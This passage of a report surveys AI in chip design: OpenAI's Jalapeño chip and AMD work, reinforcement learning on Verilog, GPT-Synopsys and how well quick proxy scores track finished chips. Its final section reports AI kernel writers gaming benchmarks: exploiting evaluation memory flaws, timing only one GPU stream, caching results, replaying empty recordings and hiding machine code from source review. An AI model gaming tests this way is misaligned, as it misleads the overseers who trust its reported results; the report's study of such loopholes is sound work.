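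OpenAI confirmed during bring-up, when engineers first test chips back from the factory, that the AI-designed changes worked in the manufactured chip. This makes Jalapeño a stronger case than AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit. The area savings are still estimates, because they compare the chip with a version that nobody made. 雷峰网 points out that OpenAI hasn't published the circuits' gate-level netlists from before and after the changes, so outsiders can't judge how good the originals were.

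OpenAI also measured the finished chip's performance on three publicly available language models, and found that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as systems with Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 chips. OpenAI based this on each chip's rated power, not the power it drew. Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's laboratory and tested the chip with SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, attribute its lead to "extreme hardware software codesign". The comparison covers everything about the chip, including its memory, network and software, so it doesn't show how much the AI-designed circuits contributed.

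### Kernels written for the finished chip

A new chip needs its own kernels, and writing them is difficult because thousands of operations have to share data and run in parallel. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip partly to make kernels easier for AI to write. Programmers specify where data sits and when it moves, so the effect of a change is easier to predict. Using its coding agent Codex with the GPT-Astra model, OpenAI got three open-weight models to run well on the chip within two months, although none was in the original production plan.

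The AI-written kernels ran selected parts of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. The parts were attention blocks and mixture-of-experts blocks (which send each piece of text through a few specialised sections of the network). OpenAI cautions that the figures don't apply to the whole model. If the selected blocks took up half of the model's running time, the faster kernels would cut the total by 17–22%, according to the formula above.

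This result comes from manufactured chips, and it compares AI with human experts on the same task. Its weakness is the human baseline, because the experts had had only months to tune their kernels on the physical chip. Jalapeño's design had gone to the factory less than a year before OpenAI published the figures. Experts who have worked on a GPU for years may be harder to beat. Even so, faster kernels have an advantage over better multipliers, because a developer can install them on chips it already owns instead of waiting for the next chip.

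### Work on AMD's processors

AMD's graphics processors were a harder test, because its engineers had already refined the circuits over several product generations. 雷峰网 says that at this stage even a gain of 1–2% in power, performance and area can take a lot of engineering work. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL for circuits that calculate, control other circuits or move data. Synopsys tools checked that each rewritten part behaved as before, then estimated its power, speed and area.

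OpenAI reports PPA improvements of up to 14% on blocks of AMD's flagship GPU. It says the two companies made about a year's progress in less than five months, which would be at least 2.4 times the usual pace. This comparison depends on an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the year's work as "allegedly condensed".

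The 14% is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI hasn't published separate figures for power, speed and area. We don't know which measure it used, but if it multiplied power, delay and area together, as *Alpha-RTL* does, a 5% reduction in each would lower the product by about 14%, since $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. A 14% reduction in power alone would give the same score. The 14% was also the best result on selected blocks, so 凤凰网 warns against expecting the same improvement from a whole processor.

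AMD's decisions are better evidence than the percentage. OpenAI says AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent to be manufactured, added others to the production files for later products, and confirmed single-digit percentage gains in important parts of its next flagship central processor. Mistakes in a commercial chip are expensive to fix, so a chip company has strong reasons to reject risky changes. But 日本時事新聞 could not find a statement from AMD itself to confirm OpenAI's account.

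Unlike Jalapeño's circuits, the AMD changes have no published results from finished silicon, and the tools' estimates may overstate the gains. For example, a model might save area by having two operations share one adder, but the circuit then needs extra logic to choose between the two sets of inputs and longer wires to bring distant data to the adder. After layout, these additions can cancel out some of the saving. Measurements from finished GPUs would show whether the gains remain.

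### Designing in C++ instead of RTL

At AMD the models worked directly in RTL, but engineers can also use high-level synthesis (HLS), in which they write the calculation in C++ and a compiler turns it into RTL. The compiler schedules the operations for each clock cycle and contains a lot of human knowledge about building efficient hardware. Ding and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps AI agents.

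Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each did the same tasks twice, once in RTL and once in C++. Each agent started from a correct but slow C++ program. In a third condition, each agent tried to improve the RTL that the compiler had generated from that agent's best C++ design. The table shows the estimated running times in milliseconds for some of the tasks.

| Task | Model | RTL only | C++ only | C++, then RTL |
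|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in a language model | GPT | 2.54 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Processing 3D sensor data for a robot | Gemini | 35.38 | 6.37 | 6.22 |
| Processing 3D sensor data for a robot | GPT | 9.22 | 2.61 | 2.20 |
| Removing duplicate object detections | Gemini | 6.16 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Removing duplicate object detections | GPT | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

Across the 15 pairs of designs that Ding and colleagues could compare, those written in C++ were on average 2.31 times as fast as those written in RTL. They report an average speedup of 2.62 for C++ followed by changes to the RTL, but for only 13 of the pairs. On those 13, C++ alone gave a speedup of about 2.16, so the changes to the RTL made the designs roughly a fifth faster.

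In the duplicate-removal task, the advantage came from how briefly Gemini could request parallel operations in C++. When an object detector marks the same object several times, this circuit keeps the best box and removes those that overlap it too much. In C++, Gemini requested 256 parallel operations with two short instructions, and the compiler produced 43,914 lines of RTL. When Gemini wrote the RTL itself, it produced 378 lines that handled at most 32 boxes at a time. The circuit Gemini wrote directly in RTL took about 15 times as many clock cycles but used far less of the chip.

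GPT did better on this task without the compiler, and it gained less from C++ overall. On the six tasks where both models succeeded with and without C++, using C++ made Gemini's designs about 3.6 times as fast on average, and GPT's about 1.5 times as fast. This suggests that human knowledge built into tools matters less as models improve, which would fit Sutton's bitter lesson. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and each experiment ran only once.

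The agents also improved on the compiler's work. In the duplicate-removal circuit, the compiler tested whether the overlap of two boxes was more than half of their combined area:

$$a + b - I < 2I$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the areas of the boxes and $I$ is the area of their overlap. GPT changed this to $a + b < 3I$, an equivalent condition that needs no subtraction. The delay of the slowest path fell from 3.60 to 3.31 nanoseconds, just under the target of 3.33.

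An agent made a much larger change to an image-processing circuit produced by a more specialised compiler. The original circuit stored four whole arrays of data, although the calculation needed only two rows and a small window at any time. The agent's version took 61% fewer clock cycles and used two memory blocks instead of 224. On another task, neither agent made any progress. Each simulation took nearly the whole time limit, so the agents had little chance to try alternatives.

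These speedups compare AI designs with other AI designs or with compiler output, so they don't show whether the agents could beat a human engineer. They were also estimated with software tools. Ding and colleagues multiplied the number of clock cycles in simulation by the clock period predicted after layout on an FPGA. The gains could differ on a custom chip, which has different building blocks and wiring.

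### Complete processors

OpenAI used two small, open 32-bit processor cores to test how well successive models could design circuits. Both cores use RISC-V, a free standard for processor instructions. PicoRV32 is intended for FPGAs, and Ibex is part of an open project for security chips.

In the first test, each model received a core's RTL code and had to make the core complete more instructions per second. A design scored zero if it gave wrong results in simulation or took up more than 16 times the original's area. For the other designs, OpenAI measured the instructions completed per clock cycle on programs the model hadn't seen, then multiplied by an estimate of the design's highest possible clock speed. The fastest design under the same conditions counted as 1.0, and each model's score was its average over all runs, including the zeros.

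OpenAI compared five models and scored 9,881 runs across the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores with about 112,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run. It scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on PicoRV32. Another newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both cores.

In the second test, the models received a written description of the processor and a template for connecting it to other circuits, but not the original code. They had to decide how data would move through the processor and how many steps each instruction would take. All five models scored higher than when they improved the existing design. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex.

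OpenAI cautions against reading too much into the higher scores, because a model that started from the description could leave out features of the original processor that contributed little to speed in the test, such as performance counters and extra instructions. OpenAI says a more realistic test would require these features, set a stricter area limit, and check timing after layout. The generous area limit matters especially for PicoRV32, whose designers wanted a small processor. A model allowed up to 16 times the area has many easy ways to make it faster.

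The averages also combine speed with reliability. A model can score 0.7 by always reaching 70% of the best speed, or by matching the best speed in 70% of runs and failing in the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore have led on PicoRV32 because it designed faster processors, made fewer mistakes, or both. The scores also don't measure how far the models improved on the human-designed cores, because the scale depends on the best design in the test.

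None of these processors has been manufactured, nor has the one that Verkor's agent designed in 12 hours. TechSpot reports that Verkor laid it out with ASAP7, an academic design kit that models a 7-nanometre process. No factory makes chips with this kit, so any speed calculated from it is a projection. Verkor planned to show the processor running on an FPGA in July 2026. Such a demonstration can confirm that the logic works and that the processor runs real programs, but it can't establish the speed or power use of a custom chip.

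Still, OpenAI's tests are useful evidence about the designer, because OpenAI gave different models the same tasks, the same tools and roughly the same budget. OpenAI reported two comparisons between model generations on improving existing code, and the newer model did better in both. The newer models may have learned from earlier chip projects, or they may just be better at programming in general. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because the models also differed in many other ways.

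## Whether the model learns from its trials, or only the chip improves

Whether trials improve the model as well as the chip depends on what the developer does with the results. For example, Google kept the TPU circuit that AlphaEvolve improved, but the search did not make the Gemini models any better at designing the next circuit.

The field's vocabulary can hide whether the model is learning. Zang and colleagues write that when a design fails a check, the error log serves as a "Gradient Signal" for the next attempt. In reinforcement learning, a gradient determines how the model's weights change, but the weights never change in the agents that Zang and colleagues call training-free. The log goes into the next prompt, where it can help the model repair the current design, but it doesn't affect later projects unless someone saves it.

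### How trials can change the designer

A developer can use trials to update the model's weights by collecting the designs that passed their tests and training the model to reproduce them, as it was earlier trained to reproduce human text. This method, called fine-tuning on successful attempts, is simple, but the model learns nothing from the failures, and a design that barely passed counts as much as an excellent one unless the developer filters the designs.

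Reinforcement learning uses failed attempts too. For RTL code, the reward usually comes in stages, because a design that doesn't compile has no speed or area to measure. *EARL* (2025) gives no reward to code that fails to compile and partial credit to code whose name and connections match the specification. It gives the highest reward to a design that a formal tool finds equivalent to a reference version. *VeriReason* (2025) uses simulation instead, and generates at least 100 different sets of test inputs for each specification.

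These rewards teach a model to write correct circuits, but not efficient ones. *ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) added rewards for power, delay and area, taken from synthesis and layout software. In each training step, the model writes eight designs for each of 32 tasks, or 256 in all. The software compiles, simulates, synthesises and measures each design. A design that fails at one stage skips the rest and scores zero on them.

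### One training step

The reward for area is the reference design's area divided by the new design's area, so a circuit 20% smaller than the reference scores 1.25. The rewards for power and delay work the same way. Chen and colleagues then compare each reward with those of the other designs for the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of design $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. It is positive if the design scored above the group's average.

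Suppose a model writes four designs for a task that asks for a small circuit. In a simplified version of the method, with rewards only for compiling, passing the tests and saving area, the advantages would be:

| Design | Tool results | Compiling | Tests | Area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't compile | −0.43 | −1.00 | −0.99 | −2.42 |
| 2 | Compiles but fails a test | 0.14 | −1.00 | −0.99 | −1.84 |
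| 3 | Passes, same area as the reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.91 |
| 4 | Passes, 20% smaller | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 2.35 |

The totals come from unrounded figures. The training software adjusts the weights to make the text of designs 3 and 4 more probable and the text of designs 1 and 2 less probable, with the strongest adjustment for design 4. When given a similar task, the model is then slightly more likely to write something like design 4.

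Compiling counts for less than the other rewards because three of the four designs compiled. Chen and colleagues multiply the compilation advantage by the share of designs that fail to compile, here 0.25, and smooth this multiplier from step to step. The multiplier shrinks as the model learns to write designs that compile, so correctness and efficiency dominate the later training.

If every design for a task earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Chen and colleagues remove such tasks from training. A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from trials. To make their models capable of this, Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned them on 29,127 examples of Verilog code collected online, with explanations written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1.

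### Results on designs the model had not seen

Chen and colleagues trained four open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 8,453 practice tasks. They tested the models on benchmarks whose circuits they had removed from the training data. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt on one part of VerilogEval, a standard benchmark.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
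|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 18.2 | 27.8 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 30.2 | 33.8 | 64.3 |
| CodeQwen | 22.5 | 31.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 27.8 | 34.7 | 62.2 |

All four models improved much more from trials than from imitating existing code. This fits Silver and Sutton's argument for learning from experience. But the comparison is uneven, because the two stages used different data and amounts of computing, and the trials began only after the models had learned from imitation.

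The results for ten attempts suggest that reinforcement learning added some new ability, as well as making the models more reliable at tasks they could already solve occasionally. After fine-tuning alone, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 54.5% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 62.2% in a single attempt and 76.9% in ten. It could therefore solve some tasks that the fine-tuned version had failed ten times in a row, though the fine-tuned version might have solved some of those with more attempts.

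The models also learned to write more efficient circuits. Chen and colleagues scored each design by multiplying its energy, delay and area, with human experts' reference designs set at 1 and lower scores being better. Training lowered the average score of CodeLlama's working designs from 0.94 to 0.76, and of Qwen2.5-Coder's from 1.04 to 0.88. Qwen2.5-Coder's efficiency depended on the rewards for power, delay and area. When the researchers trained it without them, its success rate barely changed, but its score rose from 0.81 to 1.91.

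So trials on some circuits can make a model better at designing others. However, the trained models optimised arithmetic circuits well but improved control and memory circuits less, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few of these. The benchmark circuits are also small modules, far simpler than a matrix unit for an AI chip.

Some of what the models learned may be specific to the software they practised with. For example, the reference design for a barrel shifter, a circuit that moves a number's digits any number of places at once, explicitly describes the switches. A trained model described only the shift and left the synthesis tool to choose the hardware, which resulted in a better circuit. This works only if the tool chooses well, so a model might have to relearn when to do it for a different tool.

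### Changing the weights for a single circuit

*Alpha-RTL* trains a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, for every circuit. Each copy gets 100 updates, based on 1,600 trials for a benchmark circuit and 3,200 for an industrial one. On the benchmark, the method reduced the product of area, delay and power by an average of 65.1% compared with the reference designs. The best published system that searches with fixed weights achieved a 26.1% reduction. That system used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, so the gap may not be due to training alone.

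A test on one circuit from the open-source XuanTie C910 processor shows in more detail what the training contributed. Every run had 3,200 trials and started from the same Qwen model. Some runs kept a pool of earlier designs and put a promising one into each prompt, along with its tool results. Some gave extra weight to the best designs in each group instead of using ordinary advantages.

| Weights | Reuse of earlier designs | Reduction in area × delay |
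|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | No working design |
| Updated, ordinary advantages | No | No working design |
| Updated, extra weight on the best | No | 13.3% |
| Updated, ordinary advantages | Yes | 35.7% |
| Updated, extra weight on the best | Yes | 45.3% |

A further refinement, adjusting the extra weight during training, raised the reduction to 59.4%. Each result comes from a single run, and chance had a large effect. The best scores in different runs during development correspond to reductions between about 31% and 59%.

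The first and third rows suggest that updating the weights helped, since the fixed model never produced a working circuit. But reusing earlier designs made a bigger difference, and the comparison doesn't include a run that reuses designs while keeping the weights fixed, which would work much like AlphaEvolve. Without that run, we can't tell how much of the 45.3% required training.

Even where the training helped, the benefit didn't carry over to the next circuit, because the procedure returns only the best design it found and then starts again from the original model. A developer could instead keep the updated weights, or train one model on the best designs from every run, and then check whether the last of the 49 benchmark circuits needed fewer trials than the first.

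The *ChipSeek* approach trains a model that can be reused for later designs. One pass through its 8,453 practice tasks takes about 67,600 trials, as many as *Alpha-RTL* uses on 42 benchmark circuits. A company that designs only a few circuits might do better to train on each one, but a reusable model would be more useful to a company that designs thousands.

### Notes that later runs can use

*AUTOSIZER* (Yu, Torbunov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses transistor sizes for analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. For one amplifier, a language model picked the most important transistors and cut the search from 6,561 combinations of sizes to 80. Ordinary optimisation software then tried combinations in a simulator. If the results were poor, the language model widened the range of sizes or added more transistors to the search.

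What the agent finds on one circuit can help with the next only if the agent stores it. Yu and colleagues mention LLM-USO, which builds a graph of design knowledge in one project and uses it in the next. In *LLMs in Digital EDA*, Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis (2026) name two systems for digital circuits, AutoSilicon and ACE-RTL, that keep design knowledge between sessions. They also point out that each system does this in its own way, so other systems can't easily build on it.

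Notes have some advantages over new weights. Engineers can read them and delete the ones that are wrong. A company can also give its notes to a new model on the day it arrives, whereas an old model's weights are usually of no use in a successor with a different structure. But the practice tasks and scoring software can be reused with new models. Chen and colleagues used the same ones to improve four models.

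A developer could test whether an agent finds and uses the right notes by running it through a long series of circuits twice, once with its notes kept and once with them erased before each circuit. If the notes help, the number of trials the agent needs to reach a given quality should fall over the first run but not the second.

### Practice on kernels

Kernels are in some ways easier for a model to practise on than circuits, because a developer can run a kernel on a real processor as soon as it compiles and use the measured running time as the reward.

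Without special exploration methods, a model is also more likely to produce a working kernel than a working Verilog module. Repeated sampling from an untrained model almost never yields a correct Verilog module. *Alpha-RTL* adapted its training method from TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) and used on kernels among other problems. *Alpha-RTL* reports that they found exploration mattered most outside kernel engineering. TTT-Discover adapts the model to one problem at a time, so a faster kernel from it is not evidence that the model would write the next one better.

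The same is true of AlphaEvolve's kernels. A model that did learn to write better kernels through practice could speed up AI research even if it got no better at other tasks.

### GPT-Synopsys

A much larger attempt to train a model on chip tools is under way. Synopsys (2026) announced on September 30 that it would work with OpenAI on GPT-Synopsys, a specialised model for chip design. The announcement, reprinted in Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, contrasts the plan with today's agents, which connect a general-purpose model to design tools. GPT-Synopsys is supposed to learn to run the tools expertly, interpret their output and improve designs step by step. Engineers would give it a goal, such as meeting a clock target, and review the finished work.

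OpenAI will license Synopsys's tools to develop the model. Engineers design most advanced chips with commercial tools like these, so the model's practice could be more realistic than in the academic studies *ChipSeek* and *Alpha-RTL*, which used free tools.

The announcement gives no release date, model size or training method. It also doesn't specify which designs the model will practise on, how many trials it will get, or whether its rewards will come from synthesis, finished layouts or manufactured chips. The companies don't say whether OpenAI's general models will learn from the same trials. If those models don't, GPT-Synopsys could become excellent at designing chips without improving the models that assist OpenAI's researchers.

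The companies promise not to train the model on customers' data. Chip companies would hardly use it otherwise, but their projects contain most of the world's modern designs. The model will have to practice on other designs, such as OpenAI's own chips, circuits that Synopsys owns, public code or synthetic examples. When a customer's chip comes back from the factory with a fault, the model will not learn from it unless the companies can reproduce the problem without the customer's data.

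In December 2026 Synopsys still described the model as being in development. The company's blog post, republished as Design & Reuse's *Making AI Smarter at Engineering*, describes a plan to train models on engineering results that Synopsys's tools have verified, and calls this "recursive self-improvement". It reports an early result from work with Nvidia and PrimeIntellect, in which Synopsys further trained one of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models for a verification task. Combined with Synopsys's verification agent, the model used tokens 11 times as efficiently as a frontier model, and its pass rate for test coverage (how thoroughly the tests exercise a design) was 11% better.

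This is a useful engineering result, but a weak test of learning. The comparison is with a different model, so the original Nemotron might already have done well with the same agent. The result also covers only one round of training. To show recursive self-improvement, Synopsys would have to use the trained model's work to train an even better successor.

### Whether the skill spreads beyond hardware

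A model only has to get better at designing chips for chip design to become self-reinforcing. The effect on AI progress would be larger if practice with chip tools also made the model a better AI researcher. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said when announcing GPT-Synopsys that by helping engineers build better chips, "we can build better AI". That depends on new hardware, which takes months to make, whereas a model could use improved research skills at once.

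The argument for wide transfer is that chip design and AI research involve similar work. An agent fixing a timing failure reads a long log, guesses at the cause, changes one thing and checks whether the guess was right. A researcher whose training run has gone wrong does much the same. Rewarding an agent for fixing thousands of timing failures might therefore strengthen a general habit of careful diagnosis. But the DeepSeek result that Silver and Sutton cite doesn't show whether strategies learned from rewards carry over to a different field.

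Youngman and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that learning from tool rewards stays "tightly distribution-bound" because developers define the rewards with fixed sets of reference designs, tests and benchmarks. In their view, a trained model gets better at isolated tasks but doesn't learn how a decision at one design stage affects the others. They note that leading systems pass more than 95% of the tasks on the main benchmarks for small modules. On tasks closer to real engineering, such as writing test programs, success rates range from about 3% to at most 34%. These rates come from different systems, not from one model before and after training, so they are better evidence that the benchmarks are too easy than that learning fails to transfer.

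The *ChipSeek* results are more direct evidence for the pessimists. If practising mostly on other circuits leaves a model weaker on memory circuits, there is little reason to expect it to improve the model's judgement about machine learning experiments. Davidson's view that trained networks transfer badly also supports the pessimists. But *ChipSeek* used small models and a narrow set of tasks. A frontier model that practises on chips alongside mathematics, software and science might learn something more general.

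Transfer can also be negative, because a model can lose old skills as it learns new ones (catastrophic forgetting). *VERIRL* (2025), another system that trains models to write Verilog, changes the weight of its training examples to limit this forgetting. If practice with chip tools made a model worse at statistics or ordinary programming, it could slow AI research.

Youngman and colleagues also believe that most progress in AI chip design has come from better connecting models to tools and design information, rather than from improvements in the models themselves. OpenAI's processor tests are evidence against this, since the newer models did better with the same tools.

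### An experiment that could decide it

To measure transfer, a developer could make three copies of one model. One copy would practise with chip tools, one would get the same amount of extra training on ordinary software tasks, and one would get no extra training. The software copy is needed because any extra reinforcement learning might help with research. For a fair comparison, the compute counted for chip practice should include running the simulators and layout tools, which can take more compute than updating the model.

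All three copies would then attempt AI research tasks that none had practised. They might look for the fault in a failing training run, predict which of two changes will improve a model, or raise a small model's accuracy within a fixed budget. Each would get the same number of tokens and the same computing power for experiments. Kernel writing should have a separate score, because it is both a hardware skill and a part of AI research. The copies should also design some unfamiliar circuits with an unfamiliar tool, to check whether the chip practice taught anything.

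The test would have to be large. If two copies succeed on a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the tasks, the number of separate tasks each must attempt is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Each copy would need to attempt about 1,500 tasks to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 45% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% would take about 380 tasks per copy. The developer should also repeat the training several times, since the *Alpha-RTL* runs varied so much.

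If the copy trained on chips did best on the research tasks, its skill would have transferred from chip design to research. If it beat only the copy with no extra training, extra practice helps, but practice on chips helps no more than other practice. If it was better at circuits and equal at everything else, the pessimists would be right for a model of that size, though a larger one might behave differently. Once OpenAI has trained GPT-Synopsys, it will have finished the most expensive part of the experiment and would then need to train the comparison copies.

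## How accurate and how fast the feedback must be

A model depends on the scores that chip design tools return, whether it is learning from them or only searching for one good circuit. Quick scores allow far more trials than slow ones, but they are less reliable and often rank designs in the wrong order. The better choice depends on how closely the quick score tracks the quality of the finished chip.

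### Many rough trials or a few exact ones

Suppose a team generates $N$ designs at random, scores each with a proxy and keeps the one with the best score. Let $P$ be a design's proxy score and $T$ its true quality, both measured in standard deviations above the average design. If $P$ and $T$ are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation $c$, then

$$T = cP + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,Z$$

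$Z$ stands for everything the proxy misses. It averages zero and has no connection to $P$, so picking the design with the highest $P$ neither raises nor lowers $Z$ on average. The expected true quality of the chosen design is therefore

$$E[T] = c\,m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws.

| Number of trials | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.9$ | Exact test ($c = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
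| 10 | 0.46 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 2.26 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 2.92 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 3.47 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 4.38 | 4.86 |

If an exact trial takes 17 minutes and a quick one takes a second, 10 exact trials or 10,000 quick ones take a little under three hours on one computer. If the quick results have a correlation of 0.3 with the exact ones, the quick trials yield a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations and the exact trials about 1.5, so the exact trials are the better choice. At a correlation of 0.9, the quick trials yield about 3.5, as much as some 2,200 exact trials would. If power use varies between designs with a standard deviation of 2%, a gain of 1.5 standard deviations saves 3% and a gain of 3.5 saves 7%.

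Extra trials barely compensate for a weak proxy, because the expected maximum rises very slowly with the number of trials, $N$. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.3 with the true result, a team would need about four million quick trials to match ten exact ones.

### When a search finds the proxy's errors

The formula assumes that the proxy works as well among the best designs as among average ones. But a proxy may reliably reject terrible designs and still be unable to tell a good design from an excellent one, and this may be true of AlphaChip's proxy. The formula also assumes that the designs are independent, whereas an optimiser that moves one memory block at a time produces many near-copies, which vary less than independent designs would. However, a good optimiser can reach designs that random sampling would almost never produce, so the gains can also be larger than the formula predicts.

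The most serious failure occurs when the proxy has rare but very large errors. Suppose a bug gives a perfect score to one design in 1,000, even though that design is useless. A team that tries ten designs has about a 1% chance of finding one, but a team that tries 10,000 is almost certain to find one and choose it, so searching harder makes the result worse. If the system also learns from its rewards, the problem grows, because each reward for a useless design makes the system more likely to produce similar ones.

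Milder errors can also mislead an optimiser. In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) trained a neural network to predict a layout's timing, then moved the macros in the direction it predicted would improve timing. They measured how far the slowest path missed its deadline, as a fraction of the same figure for a standard layout tool. On one processor this fraction fell from 0.82 to 0.76 over the first 20 steps, but the true timing began to get worse after step 22, by which point the layouts no longer resembled those the network had trained on.

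Giving the network's predictions more influence over the layout had a similar effect. When Chen and Han raised the predictions' weight from 0.001 to 0.01, the result improved from 0.92 to 0.82, but at a weight of 0.05 it worsened to 0.90. A team can find the best setting only by checking some layouts with a more accurate tool.

### Do layouts with good scores make good circuits?

The benchmark ChiPBench tests whether layouts that do well on a proxy also do well after the full design flow. The proxy is the estimated length of the wires between macros, ignoring the standard cells. Wang and colleagues used six methods to place the macros in the benchmark's circuits, then completed every design with the open-source tool OpenROAD. In the table, 1 is the result of OpenROAD's own placement method, and lower numbers are better.

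| Method | Proxy | Finished wirelength | Total timing violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.31 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 0.98 |

WireMask-EA had the best proxy score, 35% below OpenROAD's, but its finished wires were 10% longer than OpenROAD's. MaskPlace had by far the worst proxy score and the smallest timing violations. AutoDMP shortened the finished wires but had the worst timing. On a version of the Ariane processor, its wires were 17% shorter than OpenROAD's, and its total timing violations were more than three times as large. Wang and colleagues explain that the tools added fewer buffers, which are cells that strengthen a signal, when they repaired the timing of AutoDMP's layout.

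An estimate that includes the standard cells predicts finished wirelength much better. However, finished wirelength is only weakly related to timing, because a layout with short wires overall can still have a few long ones where delay matters most. *Mixed-Size Placement Initialization via Stiefel-Manifold Sequential Subspace Optimization* (2026) describes a method for finding better starting positions. The method shortened the finished wires by 1.2% on a design with 1.28 million standard cells, but across the designs tested, timing did not always improve when wirelength did. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) describes a system that shortened the finished wires without optimising wirelength. Instead, it left room for routing and followed the flow of data through the circuit.

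Researchers have reasons to keep using wirelength. *See it to Place it* (2026) argues that final timing and power also depend on every step after placement, so they measure the whole flow and not only the placement method. Many academic benchmarks also lack the technology files that timing analysis needs. These are fair reasons to compare placement methods by wirelength, but they don't help a company that wants a faster AI chip, because it needs the finished chip to improve, whichever step is responsible.

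The proxy also has to suit the tools that will finish the design. *EGGPlacer* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated wirelength with two placement programs that work on very similar principles. One belonged to the flow that completed the chips, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with finished wirelength and ranked 92% of pairs of layouts correctly. The other program's estimates had a correlation of 0.66 and ranked 73% of pairs correctly. An agent that practised with this second program would learn some habits that don't work in the first.

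Chen and Han measured how accurate timing estimates are when the design flow stops early, and how long they take to produce. They made 20 layouts for each of ten circuits and compared the estimates from different stages with the final timing. The last two columns below show the formula's results for a budget of 37 hours on one machine, using Chen and Han's rank correlations as $c$.

| Source of the score | Correlation with final timing | Hours per layout | Layouts in 37 hours | Expected gain |
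|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength estimate | −0.03 | under 0.01 | over 3,700 | about −0.1 |
| Timing before the clock network is built | 0.05 | 0.08 | 462 | 0.2 |
| Timing after the clock network is built | 0.38 | 0.14 | 264 | 1.1 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.20 | 185 | 2.3 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 | 3.7 | 10 | 1.5 |

Global routing decides roughly which regions each wire will cross, and detailed routing then sets its exact path. Stopping after global routing is best in this example because it takes about a twentieth as long as the full flow and ranks layouts nearly as well. Stopping slightly earlier saves little time and loses most of the accuracy. At the stage before global routing, the correlation ranged from 0.83 on one circuit to −0.31 on another, so a team that checked its proxy on only the first circuit would have trusted it far too much.

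These correlations come from one placement program with 20 different settings, and "final timing" means the open-source tools' last estimate, not a measurement of a manufactured chip. The right point to stop could differ with commercial tools or a newer manufacturing process.

### Kernels that beat the test instead of the problem

Even when a kernel runs on a real processor, its score can be wrong if the program measuring its speed is flawed. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. (CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs.) Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. Outside programmers soon found that one of the most impressive was slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid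 the check for correct results.

*Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write kernels by reinforcement learning, describes a flaw of this kind in KernelBench, a popular set of kernel-writing tasks. The test program ran a trusted kernel first to get the right answer, then ran the new kernel, which could receive the same piece of memory for its output with the right answer still in it. A new kernel that calculated only a quarter of the output and left the rest of the memory unchanged would then pass the test, and might appear four times as fast. *Kevin* fixed the problem by running the new kernel first.

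*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that its model learned to exploit other loopholes during training. The model started work on a second CUDA stream, a separate queue of GPU operations, while the timer measured only the main one. It also stored results to return when the same inputs came back, and reduced the settings that determined how much work the task involved. In each case the reward no longer measured the speed of the calculation, even though it came from running code on a real GPU and so looks grounded by Silver and Sutton's standard.

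Newer benchmarks try to close these loopholes. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 235 tasks taken from real AI models and flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for gaming the score. In one case, the software recorded a sequence of GPU operations to replay them quickly. The kernel produced the right answer during recording, but the recording was empty, so the timed replays did no work. Other submissions contained machine code disguised as ordinary text, which bypassed any review of the source code.

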